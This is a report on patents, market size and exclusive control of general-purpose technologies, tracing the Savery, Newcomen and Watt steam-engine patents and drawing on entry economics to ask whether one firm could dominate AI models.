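# Could One Firm Keep a Transformative Technology to Itself? Patents, Market Size and Rivals from the Steam Engine to AI

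## General-purpose technologies, patents and what exclusive control would mean

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Steam power, electricity and the internet are the usual examples. James Watt's firm is the best-known candidate for having kept such a technology to itself, under a steam-engine patent that ran from 1769 to 1800. The question of exclusive control now arises for artificial intelligence (AI) too. In *Old Moats for New Models*, an essay on the economics of generative AI, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj ask whether one firm or a few will dominate the supply of the large models behind products such as ChatGPT.

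### Why the gains spread

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed the definition of a general-purpose technology in 1995, and later writers still use it. In Jovanovic and Rousseau's version, the technology should spread to most sectors, improve over time and so keep lowering its users' costs, and make new products and processes easier to invent.

Few technologies qualify as general-purpose. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, the Berkeley economist Teece (2018) repeats a list of eleven clear cases, including bronze, the waterwheel, printing, railways and the laser. He places hundreds or even thousands of "enabling technologies" below these. They also improve and prompt new inventions, but need not measurably affect the whole economy.

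A single supplier could in principle profit from a technology's wide use and steady improvement by selling more of a better product. It would find it harder to profit from inventions in the industries that use the technology, because other people make, own and sell them. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) give an example in *Deep learning, deep change*. Cheap microchips made video games possible, video games spurred the development of graphics processors, and other industries now use those processors for different kinds of computing. A firm that owned only the original microchip would have had no obvious way to charge for that last use. Users also often do much of the work needed to make a technology productive. US factories saw little benefit from electric power until they rearranged their floors around small electric motors, decades after electricity arrived.

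An owner also cannot always tell in advance what to charge for. The laser had no obvious application when it appeared around 1960, but today supermarkets use it at checkouts and armies use it on battlefields. For reasons like these, Teece concludes that the pioneers of general-purpose technologies typically capture a tiny fraction of the value they create.

### What a patent gives, and four ways it fails

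A patent allows an inventor, for a fixed number of years, to sue to stop anyone else from making, using or selling an invention. It covers only what its claims define as the invention. It does not guarantee that the owner may use the invention. Someone who patents an improvement to a machine may still need permission from the owner of an earlier, broader patent on the machine itself. Lawyers call the earlier patent a blocking patent.

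The usual case for patents starts from the fact that copying is cheap. An inventor pays to develop a machine, copiers who paid nothing towards its development push the price down, and the inventor never recovers the cost. Adam Smith disliked almost every other kind of monopoly, but in 1763 he approved of this one because the reward would match the invention's merit, and a useless invention would earn its owner nothing.

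An inventor has to disclose how an invention works in exchange for patent protection. Bottomley (2016), in *The British patent system during the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1852*, shows that English judges already treated the patent as a bargain in the 1780s. The public granted fourteen years of exclusive rights in return for a specification written, as one judge put it in 1785, "in such a way, that others may be taught by it". Anyone could read the specifications in London for a small fee, including foreigners, which annoyed British manufacturers. Rivals could therefore study an invention years before they could lawfully use it.

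Every patent eventually fails by expiry. Rivals know the date and can prepare for it.

A court may also declare a patent invalid before then. English courts often annulled patents for inadequate specifications, so inventors paid draughtsmen and lawyers to prepare them properly, usually about £20 in total but sometimes as much as £200. The historian Harold Dutton found that patent owners won only about a third of their cases before 1830, while Bottomley, using a wider set of cases, puts the figure nearer to half. He also warns against reading much into the win rate. Most disputes were settled, often with the accused firm taking a licence, so the defendants who went to trial tended to have the strongest arguments.

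Rivals can also invent around a patent, which means reaching the same result by a method the patent does not cover. Teece cites survey research that found firms could do this at modest cost for many patents. For example, several drug companies can sell successful medicines of the same class, each with its own molecule and patent.

Finally, a patent may fail because nobody enforces it or because enforcement costs too much. The owner has to find infringers and then negotiate or sue, since no authority looks for them on the owner's behalf. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin, a machine for separating cotton fibre from seed, in 1794. He spent his profits on infringement lawsuits and died poor thirty years later.

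How well patents protect an innovator varies by industry. Appropriability is economists' term for the degree to which an innovator can keep the returns from an innovation. Patents give fairly high appropriability for new drugs, other chemical products and simple mechanical devices, and much less for manufacturing processes. Where patents are weak, a firm can sometimes rely on secrecy, as the makers of Coca-Cola do with their syrup, but secrecy only works if customers can buy the product without learning how to make it.

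### Four meanings of control

People who say that a firm "controlled" a technology may mean that it could exclude others, had the best version, held most of the market, or earned most of the value. This report's question is about the first of these, exclusive control, which is one firm's power to decide who may make or use the technology. That power neither requires the other three nor follows from them.

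The glassmaker Pilkington had strong patents on the float process but earned rather little from its power to exclude rivals. The process, introduced in 1959, had cut the cost of making flat glass by more than a third by 1962 and by about three quarters by 1974. Pilkington was a family firm that could not supply the whole world, so it licensed the process to other manufacturers, territory by territory, for 6% of their revenues. Most of the benefit went to those manufacturers and their customers. A richer or better-prepared owner might have held out for more, so the 6% rate reflects Pilkington's circumstances as well as the technology.

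Insulin is nearly the opposite case. Azoulay and colleagues note that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution, even though the key patents on synthetic insulin formulations expired more than two decades ago.

A large market share doesn't require the best product either. When IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, neither the design nor the components were considered advanced, according to Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 article. IBM had shipped more than 500,000 of the computers by the end of 1984.

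### The other things an innovator needs

In his 1986 article, Teece tried to explain why pioneers so often lose to later entrants. He argued that technical knowledge earns nothing by itself. To make money from it, a firm has to combine it with complementary assets, such as factories, distribution, repair services and trained staff.

Some of these assets are generic. A running-shoe factory needs little more than new moulds to make a new design, and an innovator can rent such capacity from many suppliers. Other assets are specialised, which means that the asset depends on the innovation, the innovation depends on the asset, or both. Teece calls assets cospecialised when the dependence runs both ways. Mazda's rotary engine, for example, needed repair shops with special equipment, and the shops had no other use for that equipment. Cospecialised assets are slow to build and risky to obtain by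 contract, because one or both sides must invest in something that is worthless if the partnership fails.

He then argues that who profits depends on how easy the technology is to copy. An innovator whose technology is hard to copy has time to build or buy whatever else it needs. If copying is easy, the profits tend to go to the firms that already own the scarce specialised assets, even if another firm invented the technology.

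The standard illustration is the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional X-ray images of the body. The British company EMI developed it and brought it to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide, and competitors could take a scanner apart and copy its essential features. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had the service networks. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI as the market leader, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. In 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the same year the collapse of the scanner business pushed EMI into a takeover. Courts later upheld some of EMI's patent claims and royalties kept coming in, but most of the profit had gone to other companies.

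The effect of competition on EMI is hard to isolate because in 1977 the US government began to require approval for large hospital purchases, which shrank the market just as competitors arrived. Teece also thinks that EMI could have found a partner such as Siemens. He accepts that pioneers sometimes win, as did Intel, which invented the microprocessor and still had a leading position more than thirty years later.

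The assets needed to exploit a general-purpose technology are scattered across many industries, and no single firm is likely to own them all. A patent owner that plainly cannot exploit the technology alone is in a weak position to negotiate royalties, which is roughly what happened to Pilkington. But a patent can also give its owner years to build factories, a brand and a sales network that remain after the patent expires. Azoulay and colleagues argue that technical openness has often failed to produce competition, because knowing how a product works is of little use to a firm that cannot obtain the assets needed to supply it.

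### Market size and the number of firms

A large market attracts rivals, and a simple model shows how many to expect. Suppose buyers spend a fixed total, S, on a product whatever its price, and n identical firms each decide how much to produce. The price settles at the level where all the output sells. Economists call this Cournot competition.

Each firm receives 1/n of the spending, or S/n. More firms also mean a price closer to the cost of production, and in this model each firm keeps exactly 1/n of its revenue as profit over its running costs. Its profit is therefore

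S/n × 1/n = S/n².

Now suppose that a firm must pay a one-off cost, F, to enter, and cannot get the money back if it leaves. Firms keep entering as long as S/n² covers F, so entry stops near

n = √(S/F).

*Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) gives this formula, which comes from the economist John Sutton. With S = 100 and F = 1, the market holds ten firms. Each earns 100/10² = 1, just enough to pay for entry. An eleventh firm would lose money, because its entry would lower each firm's profit to about 0.83. With F = 25, the market holds two firms, each earning 25. Because of the square root, a market four times as large holds only twice as many firms.

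A patent adds to F. In a market of 100 with a single supplier, a second firm could expect to earn 25, so it would pay up to 25 to enter, including the cost of designing around the supplier's patent. In a market of 400 it would pay up to 100. Growth in the market therefore makes a patent both more valuable to its owner and more worth attacking. Getting the patent annulled is less attractive than these sums imply, because a victory in court lets in every other firm as well. A newcomer also doesn't have to enlarge the market. In a worked example from an MIT lecture by the economist Ellison, the tenth firm to enter takes nine tenths of its sales from the nine firms already there.

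The formula depends on how firms compete. Ellison points out that if firms sell identical products and compete only on price, profits fall to zero as soon as there are two of them. A potential rival that foresees this stays out, so the first firm keeps its monopoly even in a very large market.

Sutton's own qualification is that F can rise with the size of the market, so a larger market need not hold more firms. The formula treats F, the cost of entry, as fixed by technology, like the price of a plant. In some industries, though, firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising to make their product more attractive, and such spending pays more in a bigger market. Competitors then have to match it. If S grows from 100 to 400 and this rivalry pushes F up from 25 to 100, the market still holds two firms. If F grows faster than S, the number falls.

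In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (2007, first published in 1991), Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. These markets, which include frozen food and soft drinks, are very different from the market for steam engines, and applying the result there rests on the uncertain assumption that research spending works as advertising does. Concentration may not hurt buyers. In Ford and Stern's simulation, quality rises faster than price as the market grows, so customers end up better off with fewer suppliers.

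In the simple model, a second firm stays out only if the fixed cost of entry, F, exceeds a quarter of the market's size, S. For a technology that most industries use, S is enormous, so a firm that holds the market alone must have something that makes entry extremely expensive for rivals, such as a patent that survives in court, a scarce asset, or research spending that no one else can match.

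## The first steam engines and the Savery patent, 1698–1774

A single patent covered steam power for its first 35 years. Thomas Savery, an English military engineer, obtained it in July 1698 for a pump he wanted to sell to mine owners. Mines flooded as they went deeper, and owners relied largely on horses to haul the water out. Thomas Newcomen developed the engine that eventually solved this problem, but it came to market under Savery's patent.

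### Savery's pump

Savery's machine had a boiler, a closed metal vessel and a vertical pipe whose lower end stood in the water, but no piston. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) describes how it worked. The operator opened a tap to let steam from the boiler into the vessel, and the steam pushed the water in the vessel up the pipe. He then closed the tap and poured cold water over the outside of the vessel. The steam inside condensed and left a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure drove fresh water up into the vessel. One-way valves stopped the water from running back. When the operator opened the steam tap again, the steam pushed this water up the pipe.

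The finished engine had two vessels, one filling while the other emptied, so it pumped water continuously. In his 1702 pamphlet *The Miner's Friend*, Savery assured mine owners that boys of thirteen or fourteen had learned to run it in a few days. He also conceded that many of his readers thought the engine useless.

Savery's pump was largely unsuited to deep mines. Atmospheric pressure could raise water only 20 to 30 feet to the vessel, and in practice the steam could push it about as far again. Going higher required high-pressure steam, which boilers of the time could not hold safely. The pump also burned a lot of fuel because every stroke needed a fresh charge of steam. According to the Grub Street Project's *The York Buildings Company*, a London waterworks tried one and found it unsatisfactory and wasteful. The pump did better in small sizes, supplying large houses and fountains or feeding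 waterwheels. Below about four to six horsepower, it was cheaper overall than Newcomen's engine because it cost less to install.

### Newcomen's engine

Newcomen, an ironmonger in Dartmouth, Devon, worked with John Calley, a local plumber and glazier. He probably built an engine at a Cornish tin mine in 1710, but historians usually date the first successful one to 1712. In his design the steam never touched the water in the mine. A large beam rocked on a pivot, with the rods of an ordinary mine pump hanging from one end and a piston from the other. The piston moved in an upright cylinder open at the top.

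At the start of each stroke, the weight of the pump rods pulled the piston up while steam filled the cylinder below it. A valve then shut off the steam supply, and a jet of cold water condensed the steam in the cylinder, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, which tilted the beam and lifted the pump rods. A little fresh steam blew out the used water and air, and the cycle repeated, with the beam working the valves.

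Newcomen's engine removed the limit on pumping depth, since a mine could lengthen its pump rods. The steam stayed at atmospheric pressure, so the boiler was safe and local craftsmen could build most of the engine. Nobody could yet bore a cylinder accurately enough to fit the piston tightly, so Newcomen sealed the gap with a leather disc and a layer of water. The engine still used a lot of coal, because each stroke cooled the cylinder and the next had to heat it again. Its motion was also too uneven to drive machinery directly.

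### Why Savery's patent covered both

Savery's patent covered Newcomen's engine even though Newcomen had reached the same result by a different method, which would normally count as inventing around a patent. The patent gave Savery the sole right to an invention for raising water and driving mills by "the important force of fire". The grant did not describe how the machine worked, according to *where it all began raising water by fire*, a history post from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, so it covered any engine that used fire to pump water. Such a vague grant would probably have been hard to defend in the English courts of the 1780s.

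The length of Savery's patent mattered as much as its breadth. The usual fourteen-year term would have ended in 1712, just as Newcomen's engine became usable. But in 1699 Parliament added 21 years through what became known as the Fire Engine Act, according to the American Physical Society's article *July 2, 1698* (2018). That moved the expiry date to 1733. Parliament granted the extension to reward Savery's pump, which few mines ever used, but it also covered Newcomen's much better engine, which did not yet exist in 1699.

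Some historians think the patent forced Newcomen into partnership with Savery. L. T. C. Rolt and J. S. Allen, who wrote a history of Newcomen's engine, think he joined willingly to get the patent's longer protection, and that the two men had an agreement as early as 1705. If Newcomen had taken out his own patent in 1712, it would have expired in 1726.

Newcomen may have developed his engine independently of Savery. Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, cites Stephen Switzer, who wrote in 1729 that Newcomen had his idea as early as Savery did, and the Swedish engineer Marten Triewald, who wrote in 1734 that Newcomen had known nothing of Savery's work. Savery's patent bound later inventors whether or not they had copied him, so independent invention would not have freed Newcomen from it.

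### The Proprietors

After Savery died in 1715, a syndicate called the Committee of Proprietors of the Invention for Raising Water by Fire took over the patent. Historians usually call it the Proprietors. Under its secretary, John Meres, it worked through agents and licensees in the mining districts. The most active licensees, Stonier Parrot and George Sparrow, built more than fifteen engines. They were based in Staffordshire and Warwickshire, and the historian Michael Flinn thinks this explains why those counties had far more engines than their coal output would suggest.

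The Proprietors charged royalties of up to £350 a year. At that rate, the 95 engines that Nuvolari counts for 1710–33 would have brought in about £33,000 a year by 1733. The actual income must have been smaller, since £350 was the top rate and some engines had probably stopped working by then.

In 1725 Parrot himself urged a group of mine owners to ask Parliament to repeal the Savery patent, arguing that Savery's and Newcomen's engines were distinct inventions. He had a good technical case, but the attempt failed and the patent ran its full term.

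Flinn and other historians hold that the royalties slowed the spread of the engine. The 95 engines average about four a year over 24 years, even though the machine was reliable and flooded collieries badly needed it. Another historian, Alan Smith, calls the same total "by any standards a colossal business achievement" for the time. Both judgements can be right, because cheaper licences would presumably have led to more engines, but a syndicate without royalties would have had little reason to send agents around the coalfields.

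Nuvolari adds that the Proprietors' network trained the first engine builders. Henry Beighton, who worked for Parrot and Sparrow, published a table in the *Ladies' Diary* in 1721 listing the cylinder and pump sizes needed for a given depth and quantity of water. Joseph Hornblower built engines in the Midlands and then in Cornwall. Triewald built several in the north-east of England before building a less successful one at a Swedish mine.

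These builders do not seem to have reduced the engine's coal consumption at first. *British engineering skills in the age of steam* (Kitsikopoulos, 2017) compared the coal that working engines burned with the ideal rates published by two experts of the time. It found no consistent improvement during the Newcomen engine's first 25 years, and steady progress after that. Progress began at roughly the time the patent expired, but Kitsikopoulos attributes the delay to engineers getting used to a new mechanism. He found the same delay with James Watt's later engine, but that engine was also under patent for its first 25 years, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the patents from that of engineers' unfamiliarity with the engines.

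### What changed after 1733

Once the patent expired, anyone could build a Newcomen engine without paying. Nuvolari counts 442 new engines between 1734 and 1774, or about eleven a year, which was nearly three times the earlier rate.

After 1733, the number of engines grew more than their geographic spread. Of the thirty counties for which Nuvolari dates the first engine, nineteen already had one by that year. The most important new customers were ironworks in Shropshire. They used waterwheels to blow air into their furnaces, and in dry weather a steam engine could pump water back up to keep the wheels turning. Engines also became common in the Clyde valley in Scotland, but mines were still the main market. Of the 22 engines dated 1750 in Kanefsky's database, fifteen were at collieries and five at metal mines, while the other two supplied a London waterworks and a private house in Cornwall.

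No new firm replaced the Proprietors. Instead, local craftsmen, often millwrights, assembled engines on site from several suppliers' parts. Their number is uncertain. Kitsikopoulos finds records of little more than a dozen engineers who erected engines between 1706 and 1775. But Kanefsky, in *Steam Engine Building in the Eighteenth Century*, warns that for more than two thirds of early engines nobody knows the designer, the suppliers or the erector, which means that many local builders probably left no trace. Either way, a mine far from any experienced millwright would have struggled to get an engine.

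The engine also needed a large cylinder, which very few works could make. Newcomen's first cylinders were brass. In the early 1720s the Coalbrookdale ironworks in Shropshire began to cast them in iron, which was cheaper and allowed bigger sizes. Atmospheric pressure is fixed at about fifteen pounds per square inch, so the simplest way to make an engine stronger was to widen its piston. Two Northumberland colliery engines of 1750 had cylinders 42 and 60 inches across. Because a piston's area grows with the square of its diameter, the atmosphere pushed roughly twice as hard on the larger one ((60/42)² is about 2).

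Until the early 1780s only four British ironworks could supply iron cylinders: Coalbrookdale and New Willey in Shropshire, Bersham in north Wales, and Carron in Scotland, which opened in 1760. Their capacity to make cylinders was a scarce complementary asset that every engine builder needed. No foundry had the Proprietors' legal power to stop the others from selling, and Carron was Coalbrookdale's main competitor from the mid-1760s.

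The price of coal also limited demand. A colliery could fuel its engine cheaply with coal from its own pit. Cornwall's tin and copper mines needed pumping just as badly, but their coal came by sea, and after the engine of 1710 they adopted steam only from the 1720s. Outside mining, the engine's uneven motion ruled out most uses except pumping water over a wheel. The end of the royalty solved neither problem, and in the 1760s Watt set out to reduce the engine's high fuel consumption.

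### How much had the patent held back?

The rise from four engines a year to eleven is weaker evidence than it seems that the patent had slowed the spread of steam, partly because of how historians obtained the numbers.

They come from a list that began as John Robey's card index of engines. Robey was responding to the historian John Harris, who had suggested in 1967 that Britain might have built 1,330 steam engines by 1800. Kanefsky took over the work for his doctorate, and by the time he and Robey published the results in 1980, they had found more than 2,000. Nuvolari used a later version with 2,279 entries, and the list now has over 2,500.

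The list dates 38% of the engines by the year they were first reported. A colliery engine could have been running for many years by then, so some engines in the 1734–74 total may have been built in the Proprietors' time. However, the list probably misses some later engines, because Coalbrookdale's cylinder records are good from the early 1720s to 1748 but patchy afterwards. The list covers only new construction, as Kanefsky (2024) stresses in *Explanation of the Database*, so it cannot show how many engines were at work in any given year.

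Even with perfect records, average building rates before and after the patent expired in 1733 could not show that the royalties did harm, because new technologies often spread slowly at first and then faster, with or without a patent. Suppose the number of engines built each year had grown by a steady 3% from 1710 to 1774, unaffected by the expiry. If the first 24 years had produced 95 engines, the next 41 would have produced about 441, and the actual figure is 442. This match does not prove that the royalties were harmless. Yearly figures would be a better test. A jump in 1734 would point to the royalties, and a gradual rise would point to growing skill, cheaper cylinders and new customers such as the ironworks.

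The dates when individual counties got their first engines are at best weak evidence that the patent delayed adoption. Gloucestershire got its first engine in 1735, as one would expect if mine owners there had been waiting for the patent to expire. But six Scottish counties got theirs between 1760 and 1767, about thirty years after it expired, so the patent is not the obvious reason for their timing. Nuvolari thinks the opening of the Carron works set off the Scottish surge.

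The Savery patent let its owners decide who could build a Newcomen engine from 1712 to 1733. The main challenge to the patent failed, and competitors entered the market by waiting for it to expire and then building the same engine. Its expiry clearly benefited mine owners, who could then use the engine without paying a royalty. *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* quotes an earlier writer who credited Newcomen's invention with letting miners sink to twice the depth that any other machinery had allowed.

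## Watt's engine under patent, 1769–1800

James Watt's 1769 patent gave him exclusive rights to a far more economical steam engine, but not to steam power as a whole. Unlike the earlier Savery patent, which covered every engine that raised water by fire, Watt's covered only an improvement, so anyone could still build the older Newcomen engine without his permission. Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, sold engines under the patent for 25 years, competing throughout with this simpler, unpatented machine.

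### The separate condenser

Newcomen's engine wasted coal by cooling and reheating its cylinder at every stroke. Watt connected the cylinder by a pipe to a second vessel, the separate condenser, which he kept cold while the cylinder stayed hot. When a valve opened between them, steam rushed into the condenser and turned to water, leaving a vacuum below the piston. A small pump removed the water and any air from the condenser. Watt also closed the top of the cylinder so that steam at slightly above atmospheric pressure, rather than cold air, pushed the piston down.

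Newcomen had sealed his piston with a layer of water, which would have cooled Watt's cylinder. Watt therefore needed a cylinder round enough for the piston to fit closely without the water. In 1774 John Wilkinson, who ran the Bersham ironworks, built a machine that could bore one.

Engineers compared pumping engines by their duty, the number of pounds of water an engine raised one foot for each bushel (84 pounds) of coal. The duty figures here come from Nuvolari (2001), *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*. The engineer John Smeaton improved the Newcomen engine by making a small model and varying one part at a time. In 1772 he built a full-sized engine with a duty of 9.45 million, almost double that of earlier engines. Watt's first pumping engines reached 18 million, and his mature design reached 26 million. In a mine 100 feet deep, a bushel of coal would raise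 about 42 tons of water with Smeaton's engine and 116 tons with Watt's best. Smeaton's improvements to the Newcomen engine, which anyone could copy, had narrowed Watt's advantage, but it was still large.

### Seventeen more years

Watt, a Glasgow instrument maker, had little more than experimental models when he took out his patent. The ordinary fourteen-year term would have ended in 1783. His first backer, John Roebuck, owned a share of the patent but never got the engine to market. According to *Industrial Revolution*, a guide to papers from the period, Watt first met the Birmingham manufacturer Boulton in 1768, on his way home from arranging the patent in London. Boulton took over Roebuck's share in 1774.

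In 1769, five years before he joined, Boulton declined Watt and Roebuck's offer of a licence for three counties. *The Early Diffusion of the Steam Engine in Britain* (Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann, 2011) quotes the letter in which he explained why. Three counties would not be worth his trouble, but he found it "very well worth to make for all the world". He wanted to build a factory beside a canal, with trained workmen and better tools than anyone would buy to make a single engine. He thought that it could make engines 20% more cheaply and far more accurately, but only a large market could cover the initial outlay.

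By the time Boulton took over, more than a third of the patent's life had passed without a commercial engine. Watt asked Parliament to extend the patent, arguing that the engine would need expensive equipment and years of demonstration before buyers trusted it, so the patent might expire before it had paid for itself. A committee heard witnesses in April 1775, and the Act that followed extended the patent until 1800.

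The Act added seventeen years, for a total of 31, four fewer than Savery's patent had lasted. Parliament had extended Savery's patent before anyone had built the engine that made it valuable, whereas Watt's useful invention already existed, and whether anyone would pay to develop it depended on the extension. It is impossible to know whether Boulton would have invested with only the eight remaining years, but his refusal in 1769 suggests that he had no interest in a small business.

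### A third of the coal saved

Boulton and Watt at first worked mainly as consulting engineers, instead of building the factory that Boulton had imagined. They supplied drawings, supervised construction and sold a few critical parts, such as some of the valves, at cost. The customer bought everything else from other suppliers and built the engine house.

The firm's profit came from an annual royalty equal to one third of the money the customer saved on coal, compared with a Newcomen engine doing the same work. Take a mine that spends £1,000 a year on coal for an engine as good as Smeaton's:

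- A Watt engine with a duty of 26 million needs 9.45/26, or 36%, of the coal. The coal bill drops to about £364, a saving of 64%.
- A third of the £636 saved goes to Boulton and Watt. That is £212, or 21% of the old bill.
- Coal and royalty together cost the mine £576, or 58% of the old bill, so it keeps £424 a year.

The mine needed some of that £424 to pay for the new engine. The early Watt engines, with a duty of 18 million, would have saved it less, since on the same terms its coal and royalty would have come to 68% of the old bill.

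The royalty can also be written as a formula:

royalty = ⅓ × p × W × (1/D₁ − 1/D₂)

Here p is the price of a bushel of coal, W is the year's pumping in foot-pounds, D₁ is the duty of the Newcomen engine used for comparison, and D₂ is the duty of the Watt engine. Two features of this formula shaped the firm's business.

The royalty depended on the performance of a Newcomen engine that the mine no longer ran or had never owned. Newcomen engines with Smeaton's improvements had duties between about 7 and 10 million. Taking 7 million as the standard instead of 9.45 million would raise the royalty on the same pumping by about 55%, so both sides had good reason to settle the figure by experiment. *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* reproduces the report of a committee that tested two atmospheric engines at Poldice mine in Cornwall in 1778. Over 61 days the pair burned 220 weys (14,080 bushels)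 of coal, or about 230 bushels a day. On engines in service, a counter recorded the strokes so that the royalty could vary with the work done.

The royalty also rose in proportion to the price of coal. A Watt engine that saved 6,000 bushels a year earned the firm the value of 2,000 bushels. At a colliery that burned poor coal it could hardly sell, the engine saved little money, so the royalty was small and the colliery had little reason to want the engine. Cornish tin and copper mines had to bring their coal from Wales by sea, so both the saving and the royalty were large.

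Cornwall became the firm's first important market. Boulton and Watt put up 49 pumping engines in Cornish mines between 1777 and 1801. The historian Jennifer Tann found that Cornish engines made up more than 40% of the firm's business from 1777 to 1782, and that their yearly share in the early 1780s ranged from 28% to 80%, except in 1784.

Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *The Annual Cost of Watt vs. Newcomen Engines*, argues that at the most basic level the choice between the two engines came down to annual cost. The firm's royalty, a third of the saving in coal, added to the annual cost of a Watt engine. Suppose that interest and upkeep on a Watt engine cost £100 a year more than on a Newcomen engine. Without the royalty, the Watt engine would be worth buying once it saved £100 worth of coal a year. With the royalty, it had to save £150 worth. The royalty therefore raised the coal price at which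 switching became worthwhile by half, so the Newcomen engine remained the cheaper choice in more of the country.

### Pickard's crank

The firm's second market was factories, which needed an engine that could turn a shaft. In a 1781 letter quoted in *Industrial Revolution*, Boulton wrote that "the people in London, Manchester, and Birmingham are steam mill mad". He had already been pressing Watt to adapt the engine, but somebody else held the patent on the simplest way to do it.

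A crank turns back-and-forth motion into rotation, as a bicycle pedal does. James Pickard patented its use on a steam engine in 1780, together with a heavy flywheel to even out the motion. Watt avoided the crank by inventing the sun-and-planet gear. He fixed a toothed wheel, the planet, to the end of the rod that hung from the engine's beam. As the beam rocked, the planet travelled around a second toothed wheel, the sun, and turned it and its shaft. The first engine of this kind began running at Boulton's Soho works in Birmingham in late 1782.

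Watt's sun-and-planet gear was more complicated and less effective than a crank, and Boulton and Watt switched to the crank after Pickard's patent expired in 1794. The patent had kept them from using an ancient device for fourteen years, but they could still sell rotary engines because it covered only one mechanism and Watt could produce rotary motion with another. Rivals who wanted to match the fuel economy of Watt's engine had a harder problem, because they needed a different way to condense steam without cooling the cylinder.

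Watt also patented a double-acting engine in 1782. It admitted steam to each side of the piston in turn, so the engine pushed in both directions and ran much more evenly. This gave it an advantage in cotton spinning, where jerky motion was a problem. *The Extent of Steam Power Diffusion in Britain, 1774–1800* (Kitsikopoulos, 2023) identifies the rotary engine as the main reason steam spread beyond mines and ironworks.

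Boulton worked hard to find new customers. The firm installed some of its first double-acting rotary engines at Albion Mills, a London plant of almost unprecedented size, largely to attract attention. The mill lost money, but it persuaded brewers and textile manufacturers to order engines. The firm also gave customers technical booklets so that those far away could fix small faults themselves, and it established horsepower as a standard measure. A cotton spinner who knew that one horsepower drove about 100 spindles could work out what size of engine to order and compare its cost with a waterwheel's. None of these efforts depended directly on the patent, but it gave the firm a reason to pay for them, because no competitor could lawfully sell a condenser engine to the customers the firm had persuaded.

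### Engines that needed no licence

Surviving records show that the Newcomen engine outsold Watt's throughout the patent period, although some older histories credited Boulton and Watt with practically every engine built in Britain before 1800. Nuvolari and his co-authors count 616 new Newcomen engines and 479 Watt engines between 1775 and 1800. The Newcomen total works out to about 24 engines a year, more than twice the rate of the previous forty years.

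Many buyers had sound reasons to choose the older Newcomen engine. A colliery with cheap fuel gained little from Watt's condenser, local millwrights could build and repair a Newcomen engine, and its owner paid no royalty. Durham, a major coalfield, got its first Watt engine only in 1791. By the end of the century, Northumberland had acquired 163 Newcomen engines and only 20 of Watt's.

Builders of atmospheric engines also followed Watt into the factories, supplying engines for textile machinery from the 1780s, although the motion was unsteady. In the early 1790s Francis Thompson and the Manchester firm of Bateman and Sherratt found ways to smooth it for cotton mills in Nottinghamshire and Lancashire. Other mills used an engine to pump water over a wheel that drove the machines. Kitsikopoulos finds that at least 60 engineers were erecting engines in the last quarter of the century, and he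 attributes the increase in their number to high wages, which drew in men from related trades.

Watt's share of the market depends on which engines are counted. The version of Kanefsky's list that Nuvolari and colleagues used has 2,279 engines for the whole century, of which 479 (21%) are attributed to Watt. Tann counted 449 from the firm's own papers, which would be 20% of that total. *Industrial Revolution* gives a total of more than 500 Watt engines, which may include engines sold abroad.

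Watt's share of all the century's engines understates his success, since he had no engines to sell for most of that time. The list contains 539 engines from before 1775, which leaves about 1,740 for the patent years, and Watt's 479 are 28% of those. Among the engines identified as either Newcomen's or Watt's, his share is 44%. That figure excludes some 645 engines that fall into neither group, presumably a mixture of other designs, illegal copies and engines of unknown type. The 28% figure is probably nearer the truth. Boulton and Watt's archive records the engines they built, so few of theirs are likely to be among the unidentified ones.

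Even 28% may be too high. Kanefsky says the biggest gap in the list is the huge number of small engines that new iron foundries built for textile mills and other factories from the late 1780s. Few of these engines left any record unless Boulton and Watt pursued their makers for infringement. However, a count of engines gives a small mill engine the same weight as a large Cornish pump, so the firm's share of total steam power could have been quite different.

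### How quickly the two engines spread

A new technology usually spreads slowly at first, then faster, and then slowly again as it runs out of new users. Nuvolari and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve of this kind to the running total of engines in each county that had at least ten. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−a(t − b)))

N(t) is the number of engines built by year t, K is the number the county would eventually reach, b is the year it reaches half of K, and a sets the speed. Going from 10% to 90% of K takes (ln 81)/a years, or about 4.4/a. If a is 0.24, that takes 18 years, and the number of engines doubles about every three years in the early stages. If a is 0.065, it takes 68 years, and the early doublings take about eleven years each. The study also tried a more flexible curve that can be asymmetric, and for each county kept whichever curve fitted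 better.

On average, the Newcomen engine took 68 years to go from 10% to 90%, and the Watt engine took 18. In the ten counties that have a curve for both engines, the averages are about 73 years for Newcomen and 18 for Watt.

| County | Newcomen engines built by 1800 | Watt engines built by 1800 | Newcomen, years from 10% to 90% | Watt, years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornwall | 75 | 56 | 42 | 15 |
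| Durham | 103 | 18 | 75 | 5 |
| Lancashire | 85 | 74 | 38 | 11 |
| London | 44 | 77 | 79 | 24 |
| Northumberland | 163 | 20 | 70 | 18 |
| Nottinghamshire | 16 | 18 | 70 | 7 |
| Shropshire | 74 | 44 | 114 | 17 |
| Staffordshire | 59 | 38 | 72 | 24 |
| Warwickshire | 39 | 11 | 130 | 38 |
| West Riding of Yorkshire | 100 | 22 | 44 | 20 |

These figures probably exaggerate the difference. The Watt curves rest on only 25 years of data, and in Durham on fewer than ten. Over so short a period, a temporary pause in orders can look like the end of the engine's spread, which makes the curve finish too early. The eventual totals are also guesses. The study puts the halfway year for Watt engines in Lancashire at 1810 and for Newcomen engines in Cumberland at 1878, although its data stop in 1800.

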